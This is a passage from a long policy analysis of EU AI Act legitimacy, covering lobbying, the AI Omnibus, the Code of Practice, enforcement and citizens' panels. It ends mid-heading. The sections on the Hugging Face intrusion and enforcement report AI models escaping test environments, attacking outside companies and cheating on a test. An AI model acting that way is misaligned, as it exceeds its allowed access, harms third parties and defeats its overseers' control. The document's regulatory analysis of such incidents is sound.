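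Still, EU legislators voted on their threshold. In the United States, President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations by executive order in October 2023, without a vote in Congress.

### Who lobbied, and what they got

Companies had far better access to officials than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, used the Commission's published records to count 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023 (*Byte by byte*, 2023). Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Corporate interests accounted for 66% of the meetings about AI that members of Parliament declared that year, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022.

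Some of the lobbying concerned the rules that later covered frontier models. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI's chief executive was meanwhile calling for global regulation of AI.

Meeting counts measure access, not influence. Officials who regulate an industry have to talk to it, and there are many more companies than digital rights groups. Showing influence requires comparing what companies asked for with what they got, and the results of that comparison are mixed. As OpenAI wanted, general-purpose systems were not classified as high-risk simply for being general-purpose. But the model developers who wanted self-regulation got binding duties, enforceable by fines.

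Businesses also disagreed with one another. In late 2023, the European Digital SME Alliance wanted duties for the companies that build large models, because otherwise small firms that build products on those models would bear the burden of compliance. In such disputes, lobbyists check their opponents' claims. Nobody had a commercial reason to warn of catastrophic risk, so only a few non-profit organisations and academics did.

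The lobbying continued after the Act became law. The Commission reports that when it asked in 2025 how to simplify its digital rules, several large businesses, especially non-European ones, called for a revision of the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission did not include this revision in its list of proposed amendments.

### An election three months after the vote

Europeans elected a new Parliament between 6 and 9 June 2024, less than three months after the old one had approved the AI Act. The election gave parties a good opportunity to defend or attack their records on the Act, but most of the large groups had voted for it, and none could win many votes by attacking the others over it. Follesdal and Hix's account of low salience would predict the parties' silence on the Act.

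AI did come up in the campaign. European parties' manifestos generally included a short passage on it, and innovation and technology was one of six themes in the lead candidates' televised debate on 23 May, alongside the economy, defence, climate, democracy and migration. Much of the discussion of AI, however, was about its threat to the election itself. In April the European parties had signed a code of conduct promising not to spread deceptive AI-generated content. This promise was worthwhile, but it did not help voters choose between the parties because they had all made it.

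In Parliament's survey after the election, 42% of voters said rising prices and the cost of living had encouraged them to vote, and 41% said the economic situation had. These answers give little support to the claim that voters gave a mandate for any particular rule on AI.

The election still affected AI policy. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) remained the largest group, and its candidate, Ursula von der Leyen, won a second term as Commission president. Many EPP leaders thought the EU had regulated too much in her first term, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026). Von der Leyen promised to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all companies and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones. People who voted for the EPP because of the economy helped bring about the AI Omnibus, even if they had never heard of the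 AI Act.

### Preparing the AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but many member states had not named the authorities to enforce them, and the technical standards companies would use to comply were late. The Commission wanted the rules to start once standards and other guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. It also proposed to end companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, and to drop a registration requirement for some systems.

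There were reasonable arguments for a delay. A hospital supplier that must prove its software is accurate enough, but has no agreed way to measure accuracy, may spend a lot of money on the wrong tests. It is harder to judge whether the Commission gave people who might lose from the delay a fair chance to say so.

In the memorandum to its Digital Omnibus proposal to amend the AI Act, the European Commission lists three public consultations held in spring 2025, on AI uptake, cybersecurity and data, which drew 718 responses in total. A call for evidence on the whole digital package ran from 16 September to 14 October and drew 513 responses. A separate panel heard from 106 small and medium-sized companies, and officials held many meetings with interested groups. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of Parliament, Niestadt (2026) describes the consultations as "quite brief".

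Respondents disagreed about whether to delay the high-risk rules. A broad majority of businesses, especially large ones, wanted a later start. Some asked for a year without penalties, and others for a delay of 6 to 24 months after the standards came out. Almost all the NGOs that responded, along with some citizens and standardisation bodies, opposed a delay. Many small companies mainly wanted guidance and financial help with compliance, "rather than legal changes necessarily". The Commission reported these disagreements openly but sided with large businesses on the delay.

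Companies also supplied most of the figures. At a meeting on the costs of the AI Act, one business association estimated compliance at €100,000 per high-risk project, and one company estimated its staff training at €100,000 to €150,000. In 2021 the Commission had estimated a maximum of €10,000 per company. The higher figures may be right, but the businesses that gave them had an interest in a high estimate. There was no equivalent figure for the harm the delay might do to people on whom organisations use AI, such as a job applicant whom faulty software wrongly rejects in spring 2027.

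### "Technical in nature"

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the original Act compared options ranging from a voluntary label to binding rules for all AI systems. The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for the Omnibus, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no options "that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

Parliament's and the Council's later changes make this argument hard to accept. Both replaced the flexible start of the high-risk rules with fixed dates, and both wanted to keep a simplified form of the registration duty that the Commission had tried to remove. Legislators were therefore comparing options. According to Parliament's press release, Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told entrepreneurs during the final debate that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The pause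 delays the rules for recruitment software by 16 months, so for job applicants it is more than a technical change.

The registration duty shows what an impact assessment would have added. Providers of systems used in a high-risk area, such as recruitment, may conclude that the high-risk rules don't apply because their systems perform only a narrow task. The Act required them to enter such systems in a public database. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, the Commission estimated that ending this duty would save €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, which implies about 1,500 companies. The Commission did not estimate the cost to authorities, which would find it harder to notice a company that had wrongly exempted itself and could spend as much as the total savings on one long investigation.

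In a staff document published with the Omnibus proposal, the Commission estimated overall savings of €297 million to €433 million. The Delors Centre calls the analysis one-sided because it counts savings and hardly any costs. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't mean the Omnibus was a mistake, since a full assessment might have found that the delay was worth it. With such an assessment, legislators would have known roughly what they were giving up.

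### What the Ombudsman found

On the day of the proposal, Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird told Euronews that the omnibus process bypassed the usual impact assessments and consultations. The Ombudsman was already investigating the same complaint about other laws.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) concerns three proposals that the Commission had called urgent: an earlier omnibus on companies' sustainability duties, measures against migrant smuggling and changes to farm policy. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found shortcomings that together amounted to maladministration. The Commission had never defined urgency, so its leadership could treat anything as urgent. It had kept poor records of who granted exemptions from its rules. In the sustainability case, it had given its departments less than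 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment.

These findings are not about the AI Omnibus, which the Commission justified mainly by calling the changes technical. The Commission also prepared the AI Omnibus better in some ways. It published the supporting document with the proposal, whereas it had published the equivalent documents late in the cases Anjinho examined. But two of her remaining doubts also apply to the AI Omnibus.

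In a policy paper of April 2026, two months after replying to Anjinho, the Commission said that calls for evidence would be its main way of consulting people on urgent laws. Anjinho was not convinced that this was enough. People respond to such a call before the Commission has decided what to do, and she thought they should also be able to comment on the option it prefers. For the AI Omnibus, the call closed five weeks before the proposal appeared. In October, a consumer group could say that it opposed weaker rules, but it couldn't object to the removal of a particular registration duty because the Commission hadn't yet published that proposal.

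She also could not yet tell what requirements would apply to "targeted initiatives", a new category that the Commission announced in the same paper for changes that do not significantly alter a law's aims. If a delay of 16 months counts as targeted, the Commission could make large changes to the AI Act under lighter rules in future. Anjinho closed the cases on 23 June 2026 without a further inquiry, but said she would monitor what the Commission did.

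### From proposal to vote in seven months

The Omnibus passed quickly. The committees approved their report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9. Parliament adopted its negotiating position eight days later by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). Closed negotiations began the same day and ended on 7 May. On 16 June, Parliament approved the result by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

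Support fell by 146 votes between March and June, and more than a quarter of the members who took part in the June vote abstained. Abstaining was understandable for a member who disliked parts of the agreement, because if Parliament had rejected it, the high-risk rules would have applied on 2 August without the standards. But abstaining also made responsibility harder to assign, since voters can't easily tell whether a member who abstained wanted a stricter law or a weaker one.

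Before the proposal was public, civil society organisations and trade unions published a letter demanding that the Commission stop any attempt to reopen the AI Act and other digital rights laws. Niestadt reports that the consumer organisation BEUC said the proposal went far beyond targeted changes, and that Amnesty International warned of even less protection against harmful AI systems. The EU's data protection authorities supported the proposal's general aim but opposed dropping the registration duty and changing the duty to train staff. Telecoms companies called the proposal "a positive first step" and wanted a longer delay.

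The trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The law contains both, though lobbying may not be the reason, since these were already the latest dates in the Commission's proposal and fixed dates are easier for everyone to plan around. CCIA Europe also asked for a year's grace before generative systems already on the market had to mark their output. The law gives them four months, less than the six the Commission had proposed.

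The clearest case of public pressure changing the text is the ban on AI that creates intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed it, but Parliament and the Council added it after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The harm was visible and easy to understand, few politicians wanted to defend it, and the ban was in the law within months. This is close to what Habermas asks for, a public that can interrupt routine politics when a conflict matters to it. The delay to the rules on recruitment software produced no comparable outrage, perhaps because the people it will affect do not know that it will affect them.

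### Authorised by elected bodies, made "without the people"

In the opinion piece *Regulating AI without the people*, Alrawi (2025) argues that industry groups and elite networks shaped the Act while the people most affected by AI had little say. The piece opens with Franciska Manuputty, a single mother who was ordered to repay €30,000 after the Dutch tax authorities, relying on an algorithm, falsely accused her of fraud. Alrawi calls the early consultations largely inaccessible to ordinary citizens and non-profit groups.

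The public did have formal access. In 2020, 406 individuals and 160 civil society organisations answered the consultation on the White Paper, compared with 352 businesses. The victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal also had some political effect. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the Act. The European Parliament later demanded that organisations assess how high-risk AI affects people's rights, and the final law requires this of some of them. Elected members certainly knew about the scandal, but it would take more evidence to show that it caused the change.

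Alrawi is more convincing on the difference between being able to respond and being heard. A woman fighting eviction does not look for a questionnaire on a Commission website. Someone has to go and ask her, and the procedure did not require that. The EU is not unusual in this. In *Exploring Democratic AI Governance*, Unver (2025) compares it with Brazil and Canada and finds that none of the three frameworks has robust mechanisms for citizen participation, though Brazil's bill has promising provisions on individual rights and participation.

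The Act can be defended on the grounds that citizens elect representatives to decide on laws for them, so they don't need to answer consultation questionnaires themselves. The Act does very well by this standard. Parliament asked for it, rewrote large parts of it in public and passed it by more than ten to one among members who voted for or against. Every national government agreed. Many rules that Europeans accept without complaint have weaker democratic credentials. Moravcsik would add that low participation is to be expected for a technical law and doesn't invalidate the votes.

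This defence is strongest for the prohibitions and the list of high-risk uses. The Commission published both in its 2021 proposal, and journalists, parties and campaigners had almost three years to attack them, so anyone who objects to them now lost a reasonably open argument. An elected majority also approved the 10^25 threshold, but nobody outside the negotiations could contest it before it was part of a package. For deliberative democrats, this is a serious defect, because a vote on a finished package gives people no chance to hear and answer the reasons for one number in it.

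The Omnibus also had a majority, though a smaller one. But the Commission skipped the comparison of options that might have helped the public understand what was at stake, and legislators then had to work to a deadline created by late standards and slow governments. If the standards are late again in 2027, legislators will face the same pressure. The Commission could prepare now by publishing an estimate of the harm another delay would do to job applicants, patients and pupils, so that people can debate it before the next vote.

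## Who decides how much risk from frontier models is acceptable

Parliament and the Council decided which models carry the AI Act's heaviest duties, but not how much risk from those models Europeans should have to accept. The companies that build the models decide that first. The AI Office then reviews their reasoning, mostly in confidence, and can act if it disagrees.

### From Article 55 to a release

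Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks from a model's development, as worded in RGPD's *Article 55*. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* adds the legal definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to highly capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market, for example through its effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Neither the duty nor the definition sets a limit, such as a maximum probability of catastrophe, so a provider that halves a risk has mitigated it whether or not the remaining risk is tolerable.

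The Code of Practice turns this duty into steps for companies that sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part, sets them out:

1. The provider writes a framework that explains how it manages risk and how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
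3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
4. It compares the results with its own criteria and allows a safety margin for error.
5. If it finds the risks acceptable, it may go ahead. If not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and hold the model back or withdraw it where necessary.
6. It sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision.

The criteria are usually tiers, or measurable levels of capability. Suppose two companies' highest tier covers models that can break into a well-defended network without human help. One company considers such a model acceptable if its safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse, and the other if they stop 95%. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year with each model, 100 get past the first company's safeguards and 500 past the second's. Both companies could comply with the Code if they can justify their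 figures to the AI Office. The Code also allows companies to express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" and "critical" instead of figures.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but have to fix it in advance. A company that has promised not to release a model above a certain risk tier can't quietly drop the promise when the model turns out to be profitable. But the Code lets it revise its framework without outside approval, as long as it records what changed and why, and gives the AI Office the new version within five working days.

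Companies had written such frameworks before the Code existed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the Code with five developers' frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such a provision lets the least careful company influence how much danger everyone else faces, though it may be sensible for a business.

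Value judgements enter at several points between the law and the release of a model.

| Value judgement | Who makes it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms can count as systemic | Parliament and the Council | The Act, in 24 languages |
| Which risks every signatory must assess | The experts who drafted the Code, with the Commission's approval | The Code, officially published only in English |
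| Which other risks to assess | The provider | At most a summary |
| How much risk is too much, and how large a safety margin to allow | The provider | At most a summary of its framework |
| Whether to release a particular model | The provider | The release, and at most a summary of the reasons |
| Whether those reasons are good enough | The AI Office | Usually nothing |
| Whether to order changes or impose a fine | The Commission | What the Commission announces and journalists find out |

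Signatories have to publish these summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Many companies voluntarily publish long reports on their new models, so the public often sees more than the Code requires. Still, the Code doesn't require publication on the ground that citizens have an interest in knowing the reasons.

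The AI Office receives the full report, but it does not license models. Signatories must submit the report by the day of release. They may take up to 15 more working days if they send their main reasons at once and the office considers them to be acting in good faith. This timing is tolerable for a model that runs on the provider's own computers, because the provider can still restrict it after release. But if a company offers a model for public download and the office rejects its reasoning days later, it is too late to restrict the copies already downloaded.

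The Code also asks each provider only about its own models. Suppose ten providers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that their models will cause a catastrophe. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

and over a decade it is nearly 10%. Each company may have justified its own share, but nobody has decided to accept the total.

Ordinary people appear in the Code mainly as a source of information. A provider may learn about a model's effects through methods such as lay interviews, surveys and community consultations, along with web searches and market analyses. The provider's framework must also state whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to release a model, but the provider can meet this requirement by saying that they don't.

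### Writing the Code

The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs with backgrounds in research, industry and policy to draft the Code, and invited outsiders to comment on their drafts. More than 1,000 stakeholders took part, including AI developers, academics, civil society groups and international observers, according to the project page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. They joined four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and the other three dealt with assessing risks, reducing them and managing them within companies.

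Participants could answer a survey on each draft and speak at meetings. Model providers also had their own workshops, which the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists as a separate source of feedback. If 250 people share the time equally in a two-hour working group, each can speak for less than 30 seconds, whereas a handful of companies in a workshop can explain in detail why they consider a rule unworkable. The chairs had a good reason to hear them, since only the providers knew how their models were built and tested. But a digital rights group that wanted to dispute a company's account could not attend those workshops.

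Commenting on drafts also took sustained effort. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, warned participants that feedback the chairs had accepted might not appear in the final text, and that passages the chairs had not revised might still change. An organisation that won an amendment therefore had to keep defending it for months, which large companies have the staff to do.

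In one such change, the third draft removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the second draft's list of risks that every provider of a frontier model had to assess. In the final version, non-discrimination is one of many examples that providers must draw on when looking for further risks. There was a legal argument for this, because systemic risks have to be specific to the most capable models, and much weaker programs can discriminate too. Even so, independent experts had decided which of two groups' fears every provider would have to assess.

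In August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board judged the finished Code adequate. Parliament and the Council did not vote on it. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while Meta is the most prominent company that refused (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that refuse are still bound by the Act. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information.

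The drafting was more open than the negotiations that produced the computing threshold, because anyone could see what changed between drafts. But the chairs left providers to decide how much risk is acceptable, subject to review. The chairs had little choice, since they had not been elected to set a level of risk for 450 million people. The providers' managers are also unelected, and they profit when a model is released.

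### Standards and who can afford to write them

Providers can also show compliance by following European technical standards, and those that do are presumed to meet the duties the standards cover. So far this matters most for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write most of the relevant standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France.

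The Commission asks for a standard. National standards bodies send experts to a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose working groups draft the text and try to reach consensus. The national bodies then invite comments in their own countries and vote on the draft, with larger countries' votes counting for more. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply.

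Anyone can ask to join through a national body, but taking part is expensive because employers have to pay for their experts' time. An expert who spends one day a week on a standard for three years, at €600 a day, costs an employer about €80,000 before travel. That is a small expense for a software company but perhaps two years' salary at a patients' association. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The EU pays for organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment to take part, and they can comment on drafts but not vote.

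Consultants and company engineers often know the most about testing software, so it makes sense for them to write most of a standard. But standards, like the AI Office's test methods, can contain political choices. Someone has to decide, for example, how much more often a recruitment program may wrongly reject women than men and still pass. A woman who wants to know which figure the experts chose may have to buy the standard. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has a right of access to certain standards on toy safety because they form part of EU law. The same reasoning should apply to standards under the AI Act.

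Time pressure has narrowed participation further. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that they could publish delayed AI standards directly after a successful first vote, without the usual second one, which left national bodies with one less opportunity to object. Companies needed the standards urgently, and the delay had already given the Commission a reason to postpone the high-risk rules.

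### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models, including its flagship Sol, escaped from a secure test environment. As Stan describes it, they exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's service. They did this to cheat on the test. According to Stan, nobody had previously documented an AI agent breaking out of a test on its own and then attacking another firm.

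After both companies had made the break-in public, Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The article says Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, also called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

Benifei's complaint raises the question of when a company has to tell the regulator. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code adds deadlines:

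| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, so OpenAI's deadline depends on when it traced the attack to its own test. These duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet punish a company for breaking them.

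The obligation to report serious incidents is also unclear. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, but it doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches as such. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In September, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) described a filing that the Act may not have required. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed that month that OpenAI had sent no formal report on a different security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

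Whether an incident is "serious" is therefore another value judgement, and the provider makes it first. Even a prompt report would have gone to the AI Office, not the public. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had said nothing publicly, the office might have known about the intrusion while voters, and perhaps Benifei, did not.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's formal powers took effect on 2 August, but it still prefers to settle matters in private. The European Commission's help desk for the AI Act says that "technical compliance dialogues" with providers remain the office's first choice. The office may use its formal powers when a dialogue is not enough.

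The AI Office used one of these powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same maximum as for breaking the rules on systemic risk.

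The summer's incidents then became the main subject. Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude also reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor their models' use. She didn't name the companies, but the German news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) had named both five days earlier.

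In November the Commission asked the two companies for more details, according to Uuk. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

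Any case will probably depend on whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it therefore covers neither incident, because both occurred during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 offers some support for that reading because it mentions risks from a model's "development". The research exemption lets companies experiment without regulatory paperwork, which is reasonable while an experiment stays in the laboratory, but Hugging Face was involved without having agreed to take part. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules on loss of control may not apply to the tests in which a company first discovers that it has lost control, and only legislators could change that.

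The office's size also limits what it can find out. Its evaluation unit has 36 people to check the claims of some of the world's richest companies, while the Code's chairs wanted 100 in that unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. The Swiss organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has been hiring, as the title of Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* indicates. Pour Demain, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a company has used and how its models performed in tests.

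Four months of enforcement is a respectable start for output legitimacy. The office asked questions quickly, rejected answers it found inadequate and went back for more. But the public knows about this almost entirely from speeches, spokespeople and leaks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* stresses that a request for information is not a public disclosure of findings. Confidentiality is normal at this stage, and a company under investigation deserves a chance to reply before officials accuse it in public. Companies facing a fine can comment on preliminary findings and consult the file under rules in force since 10 August, which are reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. But when a case ends, the Commission should publish its reasoning, including when it accepts a company's commitments and imposes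 no fine. Otherwise, a dispute about how much risk is tolerable could end in an agreement that only the Commission and the company understand.

### What outsiders can do

People outside the companies and the Commission have several ways to influence or challenge these decisions, but few of these apply to the criteria for acceptable risk.

The Advisory Forum has the widest membership, and its subjects include technical standards, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the forum elected two co-chairs for two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata represents commercial ones. The AI Office briefed members on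 enforcement and recent incidents. Members also adopted rules of procedure and discussed whether to advise on AI companions or AI agents, so the forum was still choosing its subjects more than three months after enforcement began. Splitting the chairs between commercial and non-commercial views is promising because it gives critics of the industry a permanent voice. But the forum can only advise, and the Code does not entitle it to see the providers' reports.

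The Scientific Panel has more influence. A simple majority of its members can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, and a third can authorise a request for information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. If all 60 members vote, that means 31 and 20 members. An alert can lead the Commission to evaluate a model, demand changes or classify it as posing systemic risk. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. Its members must publish their interests and, under the regulation published on EUR-Lex, work transparently, but they have also signed confidentiality declarations.

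The panel is a good check on the AI Office's technical judgement. Most members work in academia, so they have less reason than companies to favour a quick release. But they have no special claim to decide how much risk other people should accept. Their alerts would contribute most to public debate if the Commission published them with sensitive details removed, because journalists and opposition politicians could then ask why it had or hadn't acted.

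The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes an online tool that members of the public can use to complain about AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider through a separate channel. The notice mentions no such channel for a citizen who thinks a provider's criteria for acceptable risk are too lax. She would also struggle to write the complaint, since she might have seen only a summary of the criteria.

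An employee is in a better position, because she may know that a company ignored its own limits. The AI Office has opened a secure tool for people who work with providers to report violations. The Code's chairs had called for a dedicated channel when they finished their work. They also wanted its users to have the same rights as people who report to national authorities, including deadlines for officials to respond. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California under American contracts, and an engineer there may doubt that EU law would protect her job.

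Independent researchers may be the public's best source of information. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. These rules partly answer Lafont's objection to blind deference, because people outside the company and the AI Office can check claims and publish the results. The company still chooses the evaluators, but it must publish its selection criteria.

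Members of the European Parliament have obtained useful facts by questioning the Commission in public. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, one member asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But the Parliament can't instruct the office to reconsider a model. Its strongest sanction, a vote to dismiss the whole Commission, needs a two-thirds majority and is too drastic for a disagreement about one company's safety margin. Members can more realistically make the Commission explain itself, but this works best when they already know what to ask. In July, Benifei could ask about the Hugging Face intrusion because two companies had written about it.

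### Speed, secrecy and skill

The case for leaving most of these decisions to experts is strong. Frontier models change too fast for legislators to assess each one. Under the Code, a provider must normally update its report on its best models at least every six months. A report may explain exactly how a model breaks into a network or where its safeguards fail, so publishing it in full would help attackers. Companies could also train their models to pass a test if they knew its questions. Few politicians could tell a well-designed evaluation from a misleading one. Majone would add that officials who don't face re-election are better able to resist a government that wants its national AI company to succeed.

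These arguments justify keeping attack techniques secret and delegating the tests, but they are much weaker when applied to deciding how much risk is acceptable. Attackers gain nothing useful from learning that a provider accepts a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a major attack. People also don't need technical skill to ask who benefits from the model and who would be harmed. The Code gives most of the discretion to providers, so Majone's argument for independent officials doesn't support this arrangement very well. Providers know their models best, but they also face pressure from competition and investors to release models quickly.

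Dutch flood protection shows that politicians can set a level of risk and leave specialists to work out how to meet it. Since 2017, Dutch law has aimed for nobody living behind the dykes to have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood by 2050. Standards are stricter where a flood could kill many people at once or cause great economic damage. Engineers work out how high and strong each dyke must be. Dutch voters can decide whether they think the figure is too high or too low without understanding hydraulics, and can vote for a party that wants to change it.

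A similar figure for AI would be much harder to apply. Dutch engineers have long records of storms and river levels, but experts on frontier models have no comparable record of catastrophes. If the law set a limit of 1 in 10,000, a provider could choose optimistic assumptions and report 1 in 20,000. The AI Office would have trouble proving it wrong, and the public might gain false confidence from the number.

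Elected politicians could decide several questions without a reliable estimate of the probability of harm. These include which capabilities make a model too dangerous to offer for public download, whether a provider must prove that a model is safe or the AI Office must prove that it is not, and whether a company may relax its safety criteria because a competitor has done so. At present, providers largely answer these questions in their own frameworks, and the AI Office reviews the answers. Parliament could debate these questions in public without revealing attack techniques.

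## Citizens' panels that work across languages

Ordinary citizens could debate such questions too, at least in small numbers. In a citizens' panel, people chosen by lot learn about an issue over several days, argue about it and make recommendations. Interpreters let an Estonian answer a Portuguese participant directly, which national media seldom make possible. The Commission has held nine EU-wide panels since 2022, but none was about AI.

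### From the draw to the official reply

A Commission panel usually has 150 members, who meet for three weekends. It runs in six steps:

1. Recruiters invite people to take part, and the organisers draw the members by lot from those who are interested. For the latest panel, the recruiters went door to door in randomly selected places in every member state, according to the European Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*.
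2. Experts introduce the subject and answer questions.
3. Members discuss it in small groups, each with a facilitator. Interpreters let everyone speak their own language, as Missions Publiques' *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience* explains.
4. The whole panel meets in plenary to compare the groups' ideas and hear more from experts.
5. The groups draft recommendations, and the members vote on them.
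6. The Commission tells the members what it has done with their work.

Interpretation is hard to scale up. A group with *n* languages needs interpretation in *n*(*n* − 1) directions, which is 12 for four languages and 552 for all 24. Interpreters can reduce the number by going through a common language such as English, but this adds delay and another chance of error. Groups with few languages are easier to run, but organisers then have to mix their members between sessions so that arguments made in one group, such as by Finnish speakers, reach people in another, such as Greek speakers.

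The Commission's reply to a panel can be vague. The panel on the EU's long-term budget met between March and May 2025, and in February 2026 its members heard how the Commission was using their recommendations. The European Commission's *Citizens help shape the EU's long-term budget* calls these recommendations a central reference for the budget. But The Brussels Times' *European Commission completes long term EU budget with Citizens' Panel recommendations* reported that the Commission had left open whether it would take up the specific actions the panel proposed.

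### What changed in EuroPolis

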